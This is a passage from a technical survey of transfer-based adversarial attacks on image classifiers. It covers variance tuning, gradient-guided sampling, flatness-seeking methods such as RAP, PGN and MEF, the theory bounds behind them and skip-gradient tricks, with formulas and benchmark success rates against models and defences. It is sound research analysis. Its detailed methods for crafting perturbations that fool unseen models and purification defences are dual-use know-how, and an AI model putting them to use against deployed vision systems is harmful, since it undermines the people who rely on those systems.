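Momentum and look-ahead use one gradient per step. Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, observed that such attacks only ever learn about points along their own path, and added information from the surrounding images. Their attack draws N random neighbours of an image and averages their gradients:

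$$A(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x L(x + r_i),$$

with each entry of $r_i$ uniform between −βε and βε. They used N = 20 and β = 1.5. With a budget of 16, a neighbour can differ from the current image by 24 units at any pixel, which is further than the attack itself may ever move from the original.

For large N, $A(x)$ approaches the gradient of the average loss over the neighbourhood. Steps along this gradient increase a smoothed version of the surrogate's loss, in which the narrowest bumps are averaged out. Adversarial examples tend to transfer better from smoother surrogates, and averaging smooths the loss without retraining.

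Variance tuning doesn't use $A(x)$ directly. It uses what Wang and He call the gradient variance, which is a difference between two gradients and not a variance in the statistical sense:

$$V(x) = A(x) - \nabla_x L(x).$$

The attack adds this term to the current gradient before the momentum step. Suppose it computed the term at the current image. Then

$$\nabla_x L(x_t) + V(x_t) = \nabla_x L(x_t) + A(x_t) - \nabla_x L(x_t) = A(x_t).$$

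The 2026 review by Wang and colleagues writes the variance tuning update in a form where the current gradient cancels out, leaving only the average gradient over the neighbourhood. In that form, variance tuning would be just momentum applied to averaged gradients, and computing $\nabla_x L(x_t)$ would be unnecessary.

The original algorithm is different. Wang and He compute the term at the end of each step, at the image where that step began, and add it at the next one. The rule for their attack, VMI-FGSM, is

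$$g_{t+1} = \mu\, g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(x_t) + V(x_{t-1})}{\|\nabla_x L(x_t) + V(x_{t-1})\|_1},$$

and the first step, which has no earlier image, uses no variance term at all. Now the cancellation is incomplete:

$$\nabla_x L(x_t) + V(x_{t-1}) = A(x_{t-1}) + \left[\nabla_x L(x_t) - \nabla_x L(x_{t-1})\right].$$

Variance tuning takes the average gradient over neighbouring images from the previous step and adds the change in the exact gradient since then. This update has the same form as stochastic variance reduced gradient, one of the training methods that inspired Wang and He. In training, reusing an old average saves computation because the average covers the whole dataset and the method recomputes it only occasionally. Variance tuning doesn't save computation this way because it samples 20 new neighbours at every step.

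The delay matters less than it might seem once momentum comes in. With μ = 1, and leaving out the division by the norm, the terms in the running total cancel in pairs:

$$g_{t+1} = A(x_0) + A(x_1) + \dots + A(x_{t-1}) + \nabla_x L(x_t).$$

Every earlier step contributes its neighbourhood average, and only the newest contributes a raw gradient. This holds only approximately, because each step is divided by its own norm and a gradient therefore doesn't cancel exactly against its earlier appearance. Without momentum, the raw gradients would not cancel at all, and each step would reflect the peculiarities of two of them instead of one.

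In the two-pixel example, suppose that the neighbours of the first image have an average gradient of (0.6, −0.2). The variance term is then (0.1, −0.7). Adding it to the second gradient gives (0.7, −1.1), or about (0.39, −0.61) after the division. The running total becomes (0.89, −0.11), so pixel 2 reverses direction, whereas under MI-FGSM it would have continued in the same direction. The positive first gradient at pixel 2 was untypical of its surroundings, and momentum alone can't reveal that.

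Wang and He found large gains from variance tuning. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, VMI-FGSM fooled Inception-v4 on 71.7% of images, compared with 43.6% for MI-FGSM. On an adversarially trained Inception-v3, the rates were 32.8% and 13.1%. Both attacks fooled the surrogate on every image. Adding the Nesterov look-ahead to variance tuning raised the rate on Inception-v4 to 76.5%.

Indirect evidence suggests that the plain average works better than the delayed version. Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*, tested momentum with the plain average of random neighbours. Variance tuning reduces to this method if its term is computed at the current image. Examples made this way on ResNet-50 fooled eight other models on 63.7% of images on average, compared with 48.1% for VMI-FGSM. Both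 methods used 20 neighbours per step, but the plain average probably drew them from a wider range (32 units instead of 24), which could explain part of the 16-point difference.

### Sampling along a line, and weighting the neighbours

EMI-FGSM, the second attack from Wang, Lin and colleagues, combines the average with the look-ahead. Instead of scattering its samples in all directions, it places them along a line through the current image, in the direction of the previous step's average gradient:

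$$\bar{g}_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla_x L(x_t + c_i\,\bar{g}_{t-1}).$$

The average $\bar{g}_t$ then replaces the single gradient in the momentum rule. Wang, Lin and colleagues used 11 evenly spaced coefficients $c_i$ from −7 to 7, so the samples lie ahead of the image and behind it, and the middle one is the image itself. They also tried sampling randomly and along the accumulated momentum, but sampling along the previous gradient gave better results than either.

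In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, EMI-FGSM has a slightly higher average than VMI-FGSM (54.7% against 52.7%). It is much better against the three CNNs, with 84.7% on VGG-16 compared with 70.8%, but VMI-FGSM is better against ViT (31.9% compared with 25.2%) and against DiffPure and HGD, two defences that clean the image. The original papers show a similar pattern. They used the same kind of surrogate and reported almost the same results for MI-FGSM, but EMI-FGSM fooled the adversarially trained Inception-v3 on only 20.3% of images, compared with 32.8% for VMI-FGSM. Samples along one line may be enough for a target that resembles the surrogate, while targets that differ more seem to need samples in many directions, though this is a guess because the two attacks also differ in other ways.

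The gradient relevance attack (GRA, 2023) goes back to random neighbours. Gu and colleagues describe it as an extension of MI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM that borrows the dot-product attention of transformers to compare the current gradient with those of its neighbours. The comparison comes down to one number, the cosine $s_t$ between the current gradient and the neighbourhood average, which serves as a weight:

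$$w_t = s_t\,\nabla_x L(x_t) + (1 - s_t)\,A(x_t).$$

The attack mostly uses its own gradient when that gradient and the average point the same way, and mostly uses the average when they are nearly perpendicular. It then adds the mixture $w_t$ to the momentum total.

GRA also changes the step size for each pixel. Whenever the sign at a pixel changes from one step to the next, the attack multiplies that pixel's step size by 0.94. Five changes reduce it to about 73% of its original size. This makes perturbations smaller where the gradients conflict, so GRA's success can't come simply from using more of the budget.

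GRA averages 67.9% in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, 15 points more than VMI-FGSM, with about the same number of gradients. In Niu and colleagues' tests, GRA drew 20 neighbours from a range of 56 units either way, more than twice the range of variance tuning. At that distance the neighbourhood average probably has little in common with the exact gradient, so the cosine between them would be small and the mixture would be close to the plain average. GRA fooled the eight other models on 70.5% of images, 7 points more than the plain average did. The wider range, the weighting and the shrinking steps could each explain that gain, and Niu and colleagues' comparison doesn't separate them.

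### Gradient-guided sampling

Random neighbours have a drawback that Niu and colleagues set out to fix. Because they lie in every direction, many of them lie where the loss is lower, and their gradients may partly cancel. The resulting attack finds broad regions of high loss, but not the highest ones. Gradient-guided sampling (GGS), from November 2025, makes each sample depend on the one before it. Within a single step, the i-th sample is

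$$\hat{x}_i = x_t + |p_i| \odot \operatorname{sign}(\hat{g}_{i-1}), \qquad \hat{g}_i = \nabla_x L(\hat{x}_i),$$

where the entries of $p_i$ are random numbers between −32 and 32, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The size of each pixel's shift is random, 16 units on average, but its direction comes from the gradient at the previous sample. The very first direction is random. After 20 samples, the attack adds up the gradients, divides by the norm and takes an ordinary momentum step.

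The previous-gradient version of PI-FGSM uses the same idea between steps, while GGS uses it twenty times within each step. GGS starts every sample from $x_t$, which keeps the samples near it.

Niu and colleagues compared three ways of choosing the samples. The percentages are averages over eight models other than the ResNet-50 surrogate.

| Direction of the samples | Success on the surrogate | Success on other models |
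|---|---|---|
| Random | 97.3% | 63.7% |
| Sum of all earlier gradients in the step | 97.5% | 58.8% |
| Previous gradient only | 99.3% | 79.9% |

Looking ahead along the sum is worse than not looking ahead. Niu and colleagues attribute this to the first few samples having too much influence. The sign of a sum changes less and less as the sum grows, so the later samples all end up on the same side of the image and add little new information. Their measurements fit this explanation, since the later gradients were very similar to the final average in the sum-guided version but not in GGS. Wang, Lin and colleagues found the same pattern between steps four years earlier.

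GGS also beats GRA with other surrogates. Its lead, excluding the surrogate's own score, is about 9 points when the examples come from ResNet-50 or Inception-v3 and about 12 when they come from ViT-B. GGS's perturbations are only about 2% larger, so their size can't explain much of the lead. GGS loses to GRA against DiffPure, 42.1% to 46.2%.

These results are less certain than they look. Niu and colleagues chose the sampling range after trying several on the same nine models they report results for, while the rival attacks ran with fixed settings. Wang and colleagues' benchmark doesn't include GGS, so the only figures for GGS come from its inventors. In ten repeated runs with Inception-v3 as the surrogate, the rival method neighbourhood conditional sampling did about as well (70.4% against 69.6%, counting the surrogate), although GGS led clearly with the other two surrogates.

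### What the extra gradients buy

All these attacks take ten steps by default, but they compute different numbers of gradients. The gradient counts below use the sample numbers given earlier. The averages are as printed in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues and exclude the ResNet-50 surrogate.

| Attack | Gradients per step | Printed average | Average over the 12 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 1 | 27.7% | 21.7% |
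| MI-FGSM | 1 | 38.3% | 33.1% |
| NI-FGSM | 1 | 40.0% | 35.0% |
| PI-FGSM (patch-wise) | 1 | 44.7% | 40.2% |
| EMI-FGSM | 11 | 54.7% | 50.9% |
| VMI-FGSM | 21 | 52.7% | 48.8% |
| GRA | 21 | 67.9% | 65.4% |

The previous-gradient PI-FGSM, which is not in this benchmark, needs 1 gradient per step, while GGS needs 20. VMI-FGSM could skip 20 of its 210 gradients, because no later step uses the variance term it computes at the tenth step.

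In practice, the difference in speed is smaller than the factor of 21 these counts suggest. On ResNet-50, Niu and colleagues processed 43.5 images per second with MI-FGSM, 4.7 with either VMI-FGSM or GRA, and 4.9 with GGS. MI-FGSM was only about nine times as fast as the others, perhaps because every attack has a fixed overhead that takes up a larger share of the shorter runs.

Every attack in the table that uses more than one gradient per step beats every attack that uses one, so extra gradients clearly help. The gain also depends on where an attack measures the gradients and how it combines them. EMI-FGSM does better than VMI-FGSM with about half the gradients, and GRA does much better than VMI-FGSM with the same number. In Niu and colleagues' tests, MI-FGSM, which uses one gradient per step, reaches 28.6%, while the attacks that use 20 or 21 range from 48.1% for VMI-FGSM to 79.9% for GGS.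 All the sampling methods they tested improved up to about 15 samples per step. Beyond that, GRA and GGS still gained a little, while VMI-FGSM didn't.

In the results from Wang, Lin and colleagues, the success rate on Inception-v4 rises from 44.5% with MI-FGSM to 51.9% with the Nesterov look-ahead, 60.2% with the previous-gradient look-ahead and 72.7% with EMI-FGSM. Only EMI-FGSM needs extra gradients, so nearly 16 of the 28 points come without them. On the adversarially trained Inception-v3, however, the two look-aheads contribute 1.5 points out of 7. Better use of a single gradient helps mostly against ordinary models, and progress against robust ones seems to require more gradients.

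An attacker could also use the extra computation to run more steps, but momentum attacks can transfer worse after about the first ten. In the two-pixel example, the total starts at zero, so the first gradient alone decides the first step. GI-FGSM addresses this weakness by running five preliminary steps at ten times the normal step size, then starting the attack with the momentum they have built up. This takes 15 gradients instead of 10 and raises MI-FGSM's average from 38.3% to 44.7%. IE-FGSM, which averages the gradients at the current image and at one point ahead, needs twice as many gradients as MI-FGSM and gets 43.1%.

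These scores are still below VMI-FGSM's. Wang and colleagues note that several attacks published after variance tuning fail to beat it, and they take this as a sign that researchers have been making unfair comparisons. Of the 21 gradient-based attacks listed after VMI-FGSM in their results, ten have a lower average. One of them, AI-FGTM (36.3%), replaces ordinary momentum with Adam, a training algorithm that adapts the step size for each parameter. *Nesterov Accelerated Gradient and Scale Invariance for Adversarial Attacks* had suggested Adam as a promising next step. Another, AdaMSI-FGM (39.9%), adapts both the momentum and the step size.

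The comparison with VMI-FGSM is not quite fair to several of these attacks, though, because they use one gradient per step and VMI-FGSM uses 21. The right baseline for them is MI-FGSM or NI-FGSM. AI-FGTM scores below both, and AdaMSI-FGM beats MI-FGSM by 1.6 points but is level with NI-FGSM. Wang and colleagues still cite AI-FGTM as evidence that faster-converging optimisers transfer better, although its score hardly supports that conclusion.

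The direction tuning attack is a more convincing example of a missed baseline. It uses extra computation to calculate gradients at several points within each step, yet it averages only 41.2%, about 3 points more than MI-FGSM and well below both EMI-FGSM and VMI-FGSM.

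## Searching for flat regions of the loss

Averaging gradients over nearby images tends to lead an attack to a broad region of high loss, but only as a by-product. Several other attacks search for such regions explicitly. They are based on the hypothesis that the target's loss resembles the surrogate's but is slightly shifted. An image on a plateau would then keep its high loss when the model changes, while an image on a narrow peak would not.

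*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with a sketch of a one-dimensional loss before and after a slight change to the surrogate's weights. After the change, the attack at the sharp optimum fails, while the attack at the flat optimum still works. But a real target usually has a different architecture and separately trained weights, so the difference between it and the surrogate is rarely slight.

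### Two peaks

Suppose an image has only one adjustable value, and the surrogate's loss, plotted against that value, has two triangular peaks far apart. The first has height 10 and falls to zero one unit either side of its tip. The second has height 8 and falls to zero four units either side. An attack that only maximizes the loss picks the tip of the first peak.

Now suppose the target's loss is the surrogate's loss shifted sideways. The table gives the target's loss at the locations of the surrogate's two tips.

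| Shift | Sharp peak | Broad peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 |
| 0.1 | 9 | 7.8 |
| 0.25 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 | 0 | 6 |

With a shift of 1, the sharp peak yields nothing and the broad one yields 6, but for shifts below 0.25 the sharp peak yields more. A lower, broader peak is therefore better only if the two models differ enough.

Next, suppose the target lacks the second, broad peak but has the first, sharp peak in the same place. The sharp peak now yields 10 and the broad one 0. Making the broad peak wider on the surrogate would not help, because flatness protects against a displaced peak, not a missing one. The hypothesis therefore holds only if broad peaks on the surrogate usually exist on other models too.

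### Three measures that can disagree

Researchers measure flatness in at least three ways. Worst-case flatness is the largest drop in the loss within a distance ρ of the image:

$$D_{\max}(x) = \max_{\|n\| \le \rho}\left[L(x) - L(x+n)\right].$$

Average flatness uses the mean over random neighbours instead:

$$D_{avg}(x) = L(x) - \mathbb{E}_n\left[L(x+n)\right].$$

The third measure is the length of the gradient, $\|\nabla L\|_2$, either at the image or at the steepest point nearby. For each measure, a smaller value means a flatter region. A region where the loss is zero everywhere is perfectly flat but useless to an attacker, so attacks look for regions where the loss is both flat and high. For example, $L(x) - D_{\max}(x)$ is the lowest loss in the neighbourhood, and an attack that raises it improves both flatness and height.

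Three made-up losses show how much the measures can differ. The image is at 0, where each loss equals 10, and the neighbourhood runs from −1 to 1.

| Shape of the loss | Worst-case drop | Average drop | Gradient at the image | Steepest gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle dome, 10 − 2x² | 2 | 0.67 | 0 | 4 |
| Level at 10, with a notch down to 0 that is 0.1 wide | 10 | 0.25 | 0 | 200 |
| Fine ripple, 10 + 0.01 sin(1000x) | 0.01 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

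The dome is flatter than the notched loss by worst-case drop but less flat by average drop. The gradient at the image doesn't distinguish the two, and it makes the ripple look steep even though the ripple's loss hardly varies.

Over the same neighbourhood, some of these measures bound others. The average drop can't exceed the worst-case drop, because a mean never exceeds the maximum. The loss also can't fall by more than its steepest slope times the distance, so the worst-case drop is at most ρ times the steepest gradient. A small steepest gradient therefore guarantees a small worst-case drop, but the ripple shows that the worst-case drop can be small even when the steepest gradient is large.

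In practice, attacks have to estimate these quantities from a few samples. Even in one dimension, 20 random neighbours would all miss the notch more than a third of the time. Random sampling is a poor way to find the worst neighbour of an image, which has 150,528 dimensions.

Which peak a worst-case attack selects also depends on the radius. In the two-peak example, the lowest loss within a distance of 1 is 0 around the sharp peak and 6 around the broad one, so an attack with that radius selects the broad peak. With a radius of 0.1, the lowest losses are 9 and 7.8, so the attack selects the sharp peak.

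### Raising the worst neighbour

Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP), the attack from Qin and colleagues, works directly on the worst case. For an untargeted attack, it looks for

$$\max_{x^{adv}} \; \min_{\|n\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_n} L(x^{adv} + n),$$

with $x^{adv}$ inside the usual budget. (Qin and colleagues write the targeted version, where the attacker wants a low loss for the chosen label, so their minimum and maximum change places.)

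Each step has an inner and an outer part. The inner part starts at $n = 0$ and repeatedly moves downhill, towards the neighbour that is worst for the attacker:

$$n \leftarrow n - \alpha_n \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla L(x_t + n)\right).$$

The outer part computes one more gradient at the low point it has reached, and applies it to the image:

$$x_{t+1} = \operatorname{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\left(x_t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla L(x_t + n)\right)\right).$$

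The attack then discards $n$ and searches for a new one at the next step. The reverse perturbation only determines where the attack measures its gradient and is never part of the finished image.

Qin and colleagues mostly let the reverse perturbation reach 16 units per pixel, the same as the attack's own budget. They used inner steps of 2 units, so each outer step with the reverse perturbation needs eight extra gradients. They ran 400 outer steps and left out the reverse perturbation for roughly the first 100, a variant they call late start. In their early experiments, RAP began slightly behind the attack it was meant to improve and overtook it later. They think this is because an image that barely fools the surrogate isn't worth making stable yet. These settings require about 2,800 gradients per image, compared with 10 for MI-FGSM.

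To test whether RAP finds flatter regions, the RAP paper plots the surrogate's loss as finished examples move in a random direction. The loss varies less with RAP than without it, which supports the claim of flatness in typical directions. However, RAP optimises for the worst direction, which a plot along random directions can miss.

### Penalising the gradient

Another approach is to subtract the gradient's length from the objective, so that the attack maximises

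$$L(x) - \lambda\,\|\nabla L(x)\|_2.$$

In the two-peak example, the slopes are 10 and 2, so the sharp peak scores 10 − 10λ and the broad one scores 8 − 2λ. The broad peak scores higher once the penalty weight λ exceeds 0.25. λ plays the same role here as the radius does in RAP.

Following this objective uphill requires the derivative of a gradient. Writing $g$ for $\nabla L(x)$ and $H$ for the Hessian, the direction is

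$$g - \lambda\,H\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2}.$$

For a 224 by 224 colour image the Hessian has about 23 billion entries, far too many to compute at every step. The attack only needs the Hessian's product with one direction, however, and that product is the rate at which the gradient changes along the direction. Two gradients give an estimate. Let $v = -g/\|g\|_2$ point downhill and let $g^* = \nabla L(x + kv)$ be the gradient a short distance $k$ away. Then

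$$H v \approx \frac{g^* - g}{k},$$

and substituting this into the direction above gives

$$g + \frac{\lambda}{k}\left(g^* - g\right) = (1-\delta)\,g + \delta\,g^*, \qquad \delta = \frac{\lambda}{k}.$$

The penalty becomes a weighted average of two gradients, one at the image and one at a nearby point with lower loss. RAP also measures its gradient at a lower-loss point, but this method needs only one step to reach such a point.

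The gradient norm penalty attack (GNP) applies a finite-difference estimate of this kind to the current image. Penalizing gradient norm (PGN), from *Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023), applies it at random neighbours of that image and averages the results. In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran PGN with δ = 0.5 and 20 neighbours per step, with each pixel within 48 units of the current image. Each neighbour requires two gradients, so each step requires 40.

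In the formula Zhang, Wang and colleagues give, the downhill move is negligibly short, as is the look-ahead in NI-FGSM if its formula is taken literally. The two gradients would then be practically identical and PGN would reduce to neighbourhood averaging with twice the computation, so the code presumably scales the move differently.

### The worst neighbourhood instead of the worst neighbour

Maximin expected flatness (MEF), from *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness* (2024), combines the worst case with the average. In the notation of *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, with the signs turned round for an attacker who wants a high loss, it looks for

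$$\max_{x^{adv}} \; \min_{\|n\| \le \rho} \; \mathbb{E}_r\left[L(x^{adv} + n + r)\right],$$

where $r$ is a small random offset. RAP looks for the single worst neighbour, while MEF looks for the small neighbourhood with the lowest average loss.

On the notched loss, RAP would find the bottom of the notch and score the region 0. If $r$ ranges over 0.2 either way, MEF averages over a window four times as wide as the notch, and the lowest average is 8.75. MEF therefore largely ignores a dip that narrow, which is probably an advantage because two separately trained models are unlikely to share such a fine detail.

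MEF also saves computation in the inner search. According to Wang and colleagues, it approximates the worst neighbourhoods by neighbourhood conditional sampling, in which each sample depends on earlier gradients, and it reuses the outer step's gradients for the inner step. The same gradient gives both the uphill direction for moving the image and the downhill direction for the next search. RAP, by contrast, uses eight of every nine gradients for the search alone.

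### Scores in the benchmark

MEF has the highest average among the gradient-based attacks in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, followed by PGN. The table also includes VMI-FGSM and GRA, which average gradients over random neighbours without a flatness term. All figures are percentages for adversarial examples made on ResNet-50.

| Attack | Printed average | Average over the 12 targets | ViT | Adversarially trained model |
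|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNP | 43.6 | 38.9 | 16.9 | 41.2 |
| VMI-FGSM | 52.7 | 48.8 | 31.9 | 41.9 |
| RAP | 53.6 | 49.8 | 23.8 | 42.9 |
| GRA | 67.9 | 65.4 | 46.3 | 49.7 |
| PGN | 70.6 | 68.2 | 50.1 | 49.0 |
| MEF | 77.5 | 75.7 | 68.4 | 47.6 |

(Two of the benchmark's authors, Xiaosen Wang and Zhijin Ge, also worked on PGN.)

MEF's lead comes from undefended models, especially transformers. Its success rate on ViT is 18 percentage points higher than PGN's, but it is slightly behind both PGN and GRA on the adversarially trained model. None of the attacks does much better on that model than plain I-FGSM, which already scores 39.7%.

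RAP's result is disappointing for an attack designed around the worst case. It beats VMI-FGSM on VGG-16 (87.8% against 70.8%) but clearly loses to it on ViT and on the denoising defence HGD (26.5% against 47.5%). These losses are probably not due to too few steps. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues ran RAP for 400 steps on ResNet-50, it fooled their ViT on 25.2% of images, about the same as in the benchmark.

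Wang and colleagues conclude that making adversarial examples in flat regions tends to improve transfer. The scores fit that conclusion, but averaging more gradients could also explain them. GNP, which penalises the gradient at a single point, scores 43.6%, and IE-FGSM, which averages two gradients without a penalty, scores 43.1%. PGN, which applies the penalty at many neighbours, scores 27 points higher than GNP. But it leads GRA, which uses neighbours without a penalty, by less than 3 points, and with the settings above it computes nearly twice as many gradients as GRA. Adding a penalty to an attack that already uses neighbours therefore seems to gain very little. The attacks differ in several ways, so these comparisons don't show which explanation is right. Running PGN with δ = 0 and twice as many neighbours would be a much cleaner test, because it removes the penalty and keeps the number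 of gradients the same.

MEF's lead of almost 10 points over GRA is harder to explain without flatness, but its objective also contains a neighbourhood average, and part of the lead may come from better-chosen samples. The success of gradient-guided sampling (GGS) also fits poorly with the flatness account, because GGS chooses samples uphill from the current image, which is the opposite of searching for the worst neighbour.

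### Does flatness cause transfer?

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima*, which introduces PGN, and *Boosting Adversarial Transferability with Low-Cost Optimization via Maximin Expected Flatness*, which introduces MEF, both report that flatness improves transfer in experiments but acknowledge that theoretical analysis of the link is lacking. Tao, Peng and Wang are less cautious in *Prompting Adversarial Transferability via Path Flatness Attack*, where they credit recent studies with showing that flatter loss surfaces consistently give better transfer.

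In 2024, Fan, Li and colleagues, in *Transferability Bound Theory*, challenged this belief with what they describe as the first theoretical bound on transferability. Let $D(x)$ be the target's loss minus the surrogate's loss at an image $x$. A transferable example should keep its high loss on the target, so $D$ should stay small after the attack adds its perturbation δ. Under several assumptions, and for small $\|\delta\|_2^2$, the bound is

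$$\mathbb{E}\left[D(x+\delta)^2\right] \le M + (1+C)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\|\delta\|_2^2\,\|\nabla L(x+\delta)\|_2^2\right] + 2\,\mathbb{E}\left[\|\delta\|_2^2 \sum_i \left|\nabla^2 L(x+\delta)_{ii}\right|\right],$$

where $L$ is the surrogate's loss and $C$ is at most 1. The term $M$ measures how much the two models differ on clean images, both in their losses and in their gradients. The next term is the gradient's length at the adversarial example, which Fan and colleagues identify with flatness. The last term is curvature. An example can have a small gradient and a large curvature, so making the gradient small does not make the whole bound small.

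Their example is the function sin(x²), which has peaks of height 1 at x ≈ 1.25 and x ≈ 2.80. The slope is zero at both peaks, so a penalty on the slope there is the same for both. But the second peak is five times as sharply curved, with a second derivative of about −31.4 compared with −6.3 at the first.

This is a good argument against measuring flatness by the gradient at one point, but a weaker one against flatness in general, because the second peak isn't flat by the worst-case or the average measure either. TPA, the attack that Fan and colleagues propose, still looks for flat regions but defines flatness more strictly. It penalises the average gradient length over random neighbours, and if the gradient is close to zero throughout a neighbourhood, the curvature there must be small too. Fan and colleagues describe PGN as penalising only the gradient at the example itself, but PGN also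 samples neighbours, which makes it nearly the same as TPA.

The bound is only an upper limit on the change in loss, so an example for which it is high may still transfer well. It also requires a small $\|\delta\|_2^2$, but with a budget of 16/255 at every pixel of a 224 by 224 image, that quantity can reach about 593. Models that agree on clean images can also have very different gradients, although Fan and colleagues expect them to be similar and $M$ therefore to be modest in practice. The ordinary ResNet-18 and VGG-16 both classify CIFAR-10 well, yet their gradients are almost perpendicular, with an average cosine of 0.141.

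From ResNet-50, TPA fooled ViT on 93.5% of images, compared with 62.6% for RAP. Some of this high rate reflects an easier test, because MI-FGSM fooled the same ViT on 43.1% of images here but on 14.5% in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. Fan and colleagues also ran every attack for 20 steps, a twentieth of the number used in the RAP paper. They did not compare TPA with PGN, which would have shown whether the new penalty adds anything.

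The flatness side now has a bound too. *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025), which shares two authors with the RAP paper, treats models as samples from a distribution. It bounds the expected failure of an attack on the target distribution by a sum:

$$R_{target} \le R_{surrogate} + \text{sharpness} + \frac{1}{c_1}\,\text{discrepancy} + c_2 r + \epsilon_K.$$

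$R_{surrogate}$ is the attack's average failure on the K surrogates. Sharpness, which RAP is designed to reduce, is the largest increase in that failure within a small neighbourhood. Discrepancy measures how differently the surrogate and target distributions respond to examples that work well on the surrogates, where $r$ is the cut-off for working well. The last term, $\epsilon_K$, accounts for having only K surrogates, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants.

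This gives flatness a definite role, but the paper states that low sharpness alone can't guarantee high transferability. In the two-peak example, displacing the peaks lowers the target's loss five times as much at the sharp tip as at the broad one, and the sharpness term is correspondingly larger for the sharp peak. If the target lacks a peak, that difference appears in the discrepancy term. An attacker can't compute this term because the target is unknown, and can only try to reduce it by choosing varied surrogates. The resulting attack, DRAP, uses varied surrogates and computes a separate reverse perturbation for each, because a shared one is a compromise between models that is weaker against each one.

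Strictly speaking, the bound is vacuous for most of the attacks it is meant to explain, because the term $\epsilon_K$ has K − 1 in its denominator and is infinite with a single surrogate. RAP, PGN and MEF each used one surrogate in the benchmark.

### Deceptive flatness

Zhang, Wang and colleagues agree that flatness helps but argue that existing attacks find the wrong kind. RAP can get stuck in a poor region if its radius or its search steps are too small. PGN can settle on a small flat patch with sharp changes in the loss nearby, which they call deceptive flatness. Their objective therefore penalises a mixture of the worst-case drop and the steepest gradient.

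The mixture would be largely redundant if the measurements were exact, because the steepest gradient in a neighbourhood already limits the worst-case drop there. A cliff inside the neighbourhood would therefore show up in PGN's own measure. Deceptive flatness has to come either from cliffs just outside the neighbourhood or from sampling too few points to detect the cliffs inside it. The second is a weakness in PGN's search rather than in its definition of flatness.

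The adversarial flatness attack (AFA) transfers better than the attacks it was compared with. When adversarial examples are crafted on Inception-v3, AFA's success rate averages 91.9% on six other CNNs, compared with 87.0% for PGN and about 79% for both RAP and neighbourhood conditional sampling. On ViT-B/16, AFA reaches 56.7% and PGN 50.7%. The lead is smaller when the examples are crafted on ResNet-50, with AFA at 48.7% on ViT-B/16 and PGN at 47.7%. Plots of the loss around a few examples also show flatter peaks for AFA than for the other attacks.

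It is doubtful that the flatness terms produce this improvement. For each of its 20 neighbours AFA computes four gradients, $g_0$ to $g_3$, at points a short move apart, which makes 80 gradients per step, twice as many as PGN. The original objective combined them as

$$g_0 + \lambda_f\left[\tfrac{1}{2}(g_1 - g_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}(g_3 - g_2)\right],$$

where the bracket is the finite-difference version of the flatness penalty. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that the direction could flip after about seven steps, and they fixed this by adding $g_1 + g_2 + g_3$ to the sum. In their ablation, the version with these extra gradients did much better than the version without them.

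AFA sets $\lambda_f$ to half the step size of 1.6/255, or about 0.003. After collecting terms, the final sum gives $g_0$ and $g_2$ weights of about 0.998 each, and $g_1$ and $g_3$ about 1.002 each. If the code matches the paper, AFA is almost exactly a plain average of gradients at 80 nearby points, and the flatness penalty changes the weights by less than 0.2%.

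## Changing how gradients pass back through the network

Momentum, neighbourhood averaging and flatness penalties all start from the surrogate's true gradient. Another group of attacks alters the backward pass that computes this gradient. These attacks mostly leave the image, the loss and the surrogate's predictions unchanged, but the backward pass no longer returns the true gradient of the loss. Adversarial examples made with the modified gradient often transfer better, and the attacks need no extra gradient computations.

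### The backward pass through a residual block

A backward pass starts at the loss and works towards the pixels, multiplying by the derivative of each layer in turn. Many layers in most CNNs are rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input $u$ if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The derivative of a ReLU is 1 when $u$ is positive and 0 when it is negative, so a unit with a negative input is "off" and blocks the gradient.

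ResNets and transformers also have skip connections. A residual block computes

$$z_{i+1} = z_i + f_{i+1}(z_i),$$

where $f_{i+1}$ is a residual branch of a few layers and the skip connection carries $z_i$ past it unchanged. The block's derivative is $1 + f'_{i+1}$, so for three blocks

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_0} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_3}\,(1+f'_3)(1+f'_2)(1+f'_1).$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives eight terms, one for each path the gradient can take. One path uses only skip connections, and another passes through all three branches. (In a real network the derivatives are matrices, but the same expansion holds.)

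### Favouring the skip connections

The skip gradient method (SGM), from 2020, multiplies the derivative of every residual branch by a decay factor γ between 0 and 1, so each bracket becomes $1 + \gamma f'_i$. A path through $k$ branches keeps $\gamma^k$ of its weight, which is one eighth for three branches with γ = 0.5. The path that uses only skip connections keeps its full weight. ResNet-50 has 16 residual blocks. If branches and skip connections carried equally strong gradients, the average path, weighted by gradient, would pass through 8 branches in ordinary backpropagation and about 5.3 with γ = 0.5.

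*On the Adversarial Transferability of Generalized "Skip Connections"* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment behind SGM. Iterated attacks on ResNet-18 fooled VGG-19 on 52.5% of images when they used the full gradient, and on 62.1% when they left out the gradient through the last two residual branches. Leaving out too many branches makes the attack worse, because the skip connections alone carry little information about the image. SGM therefore shrinks the gradient through the branches instead of removing it.

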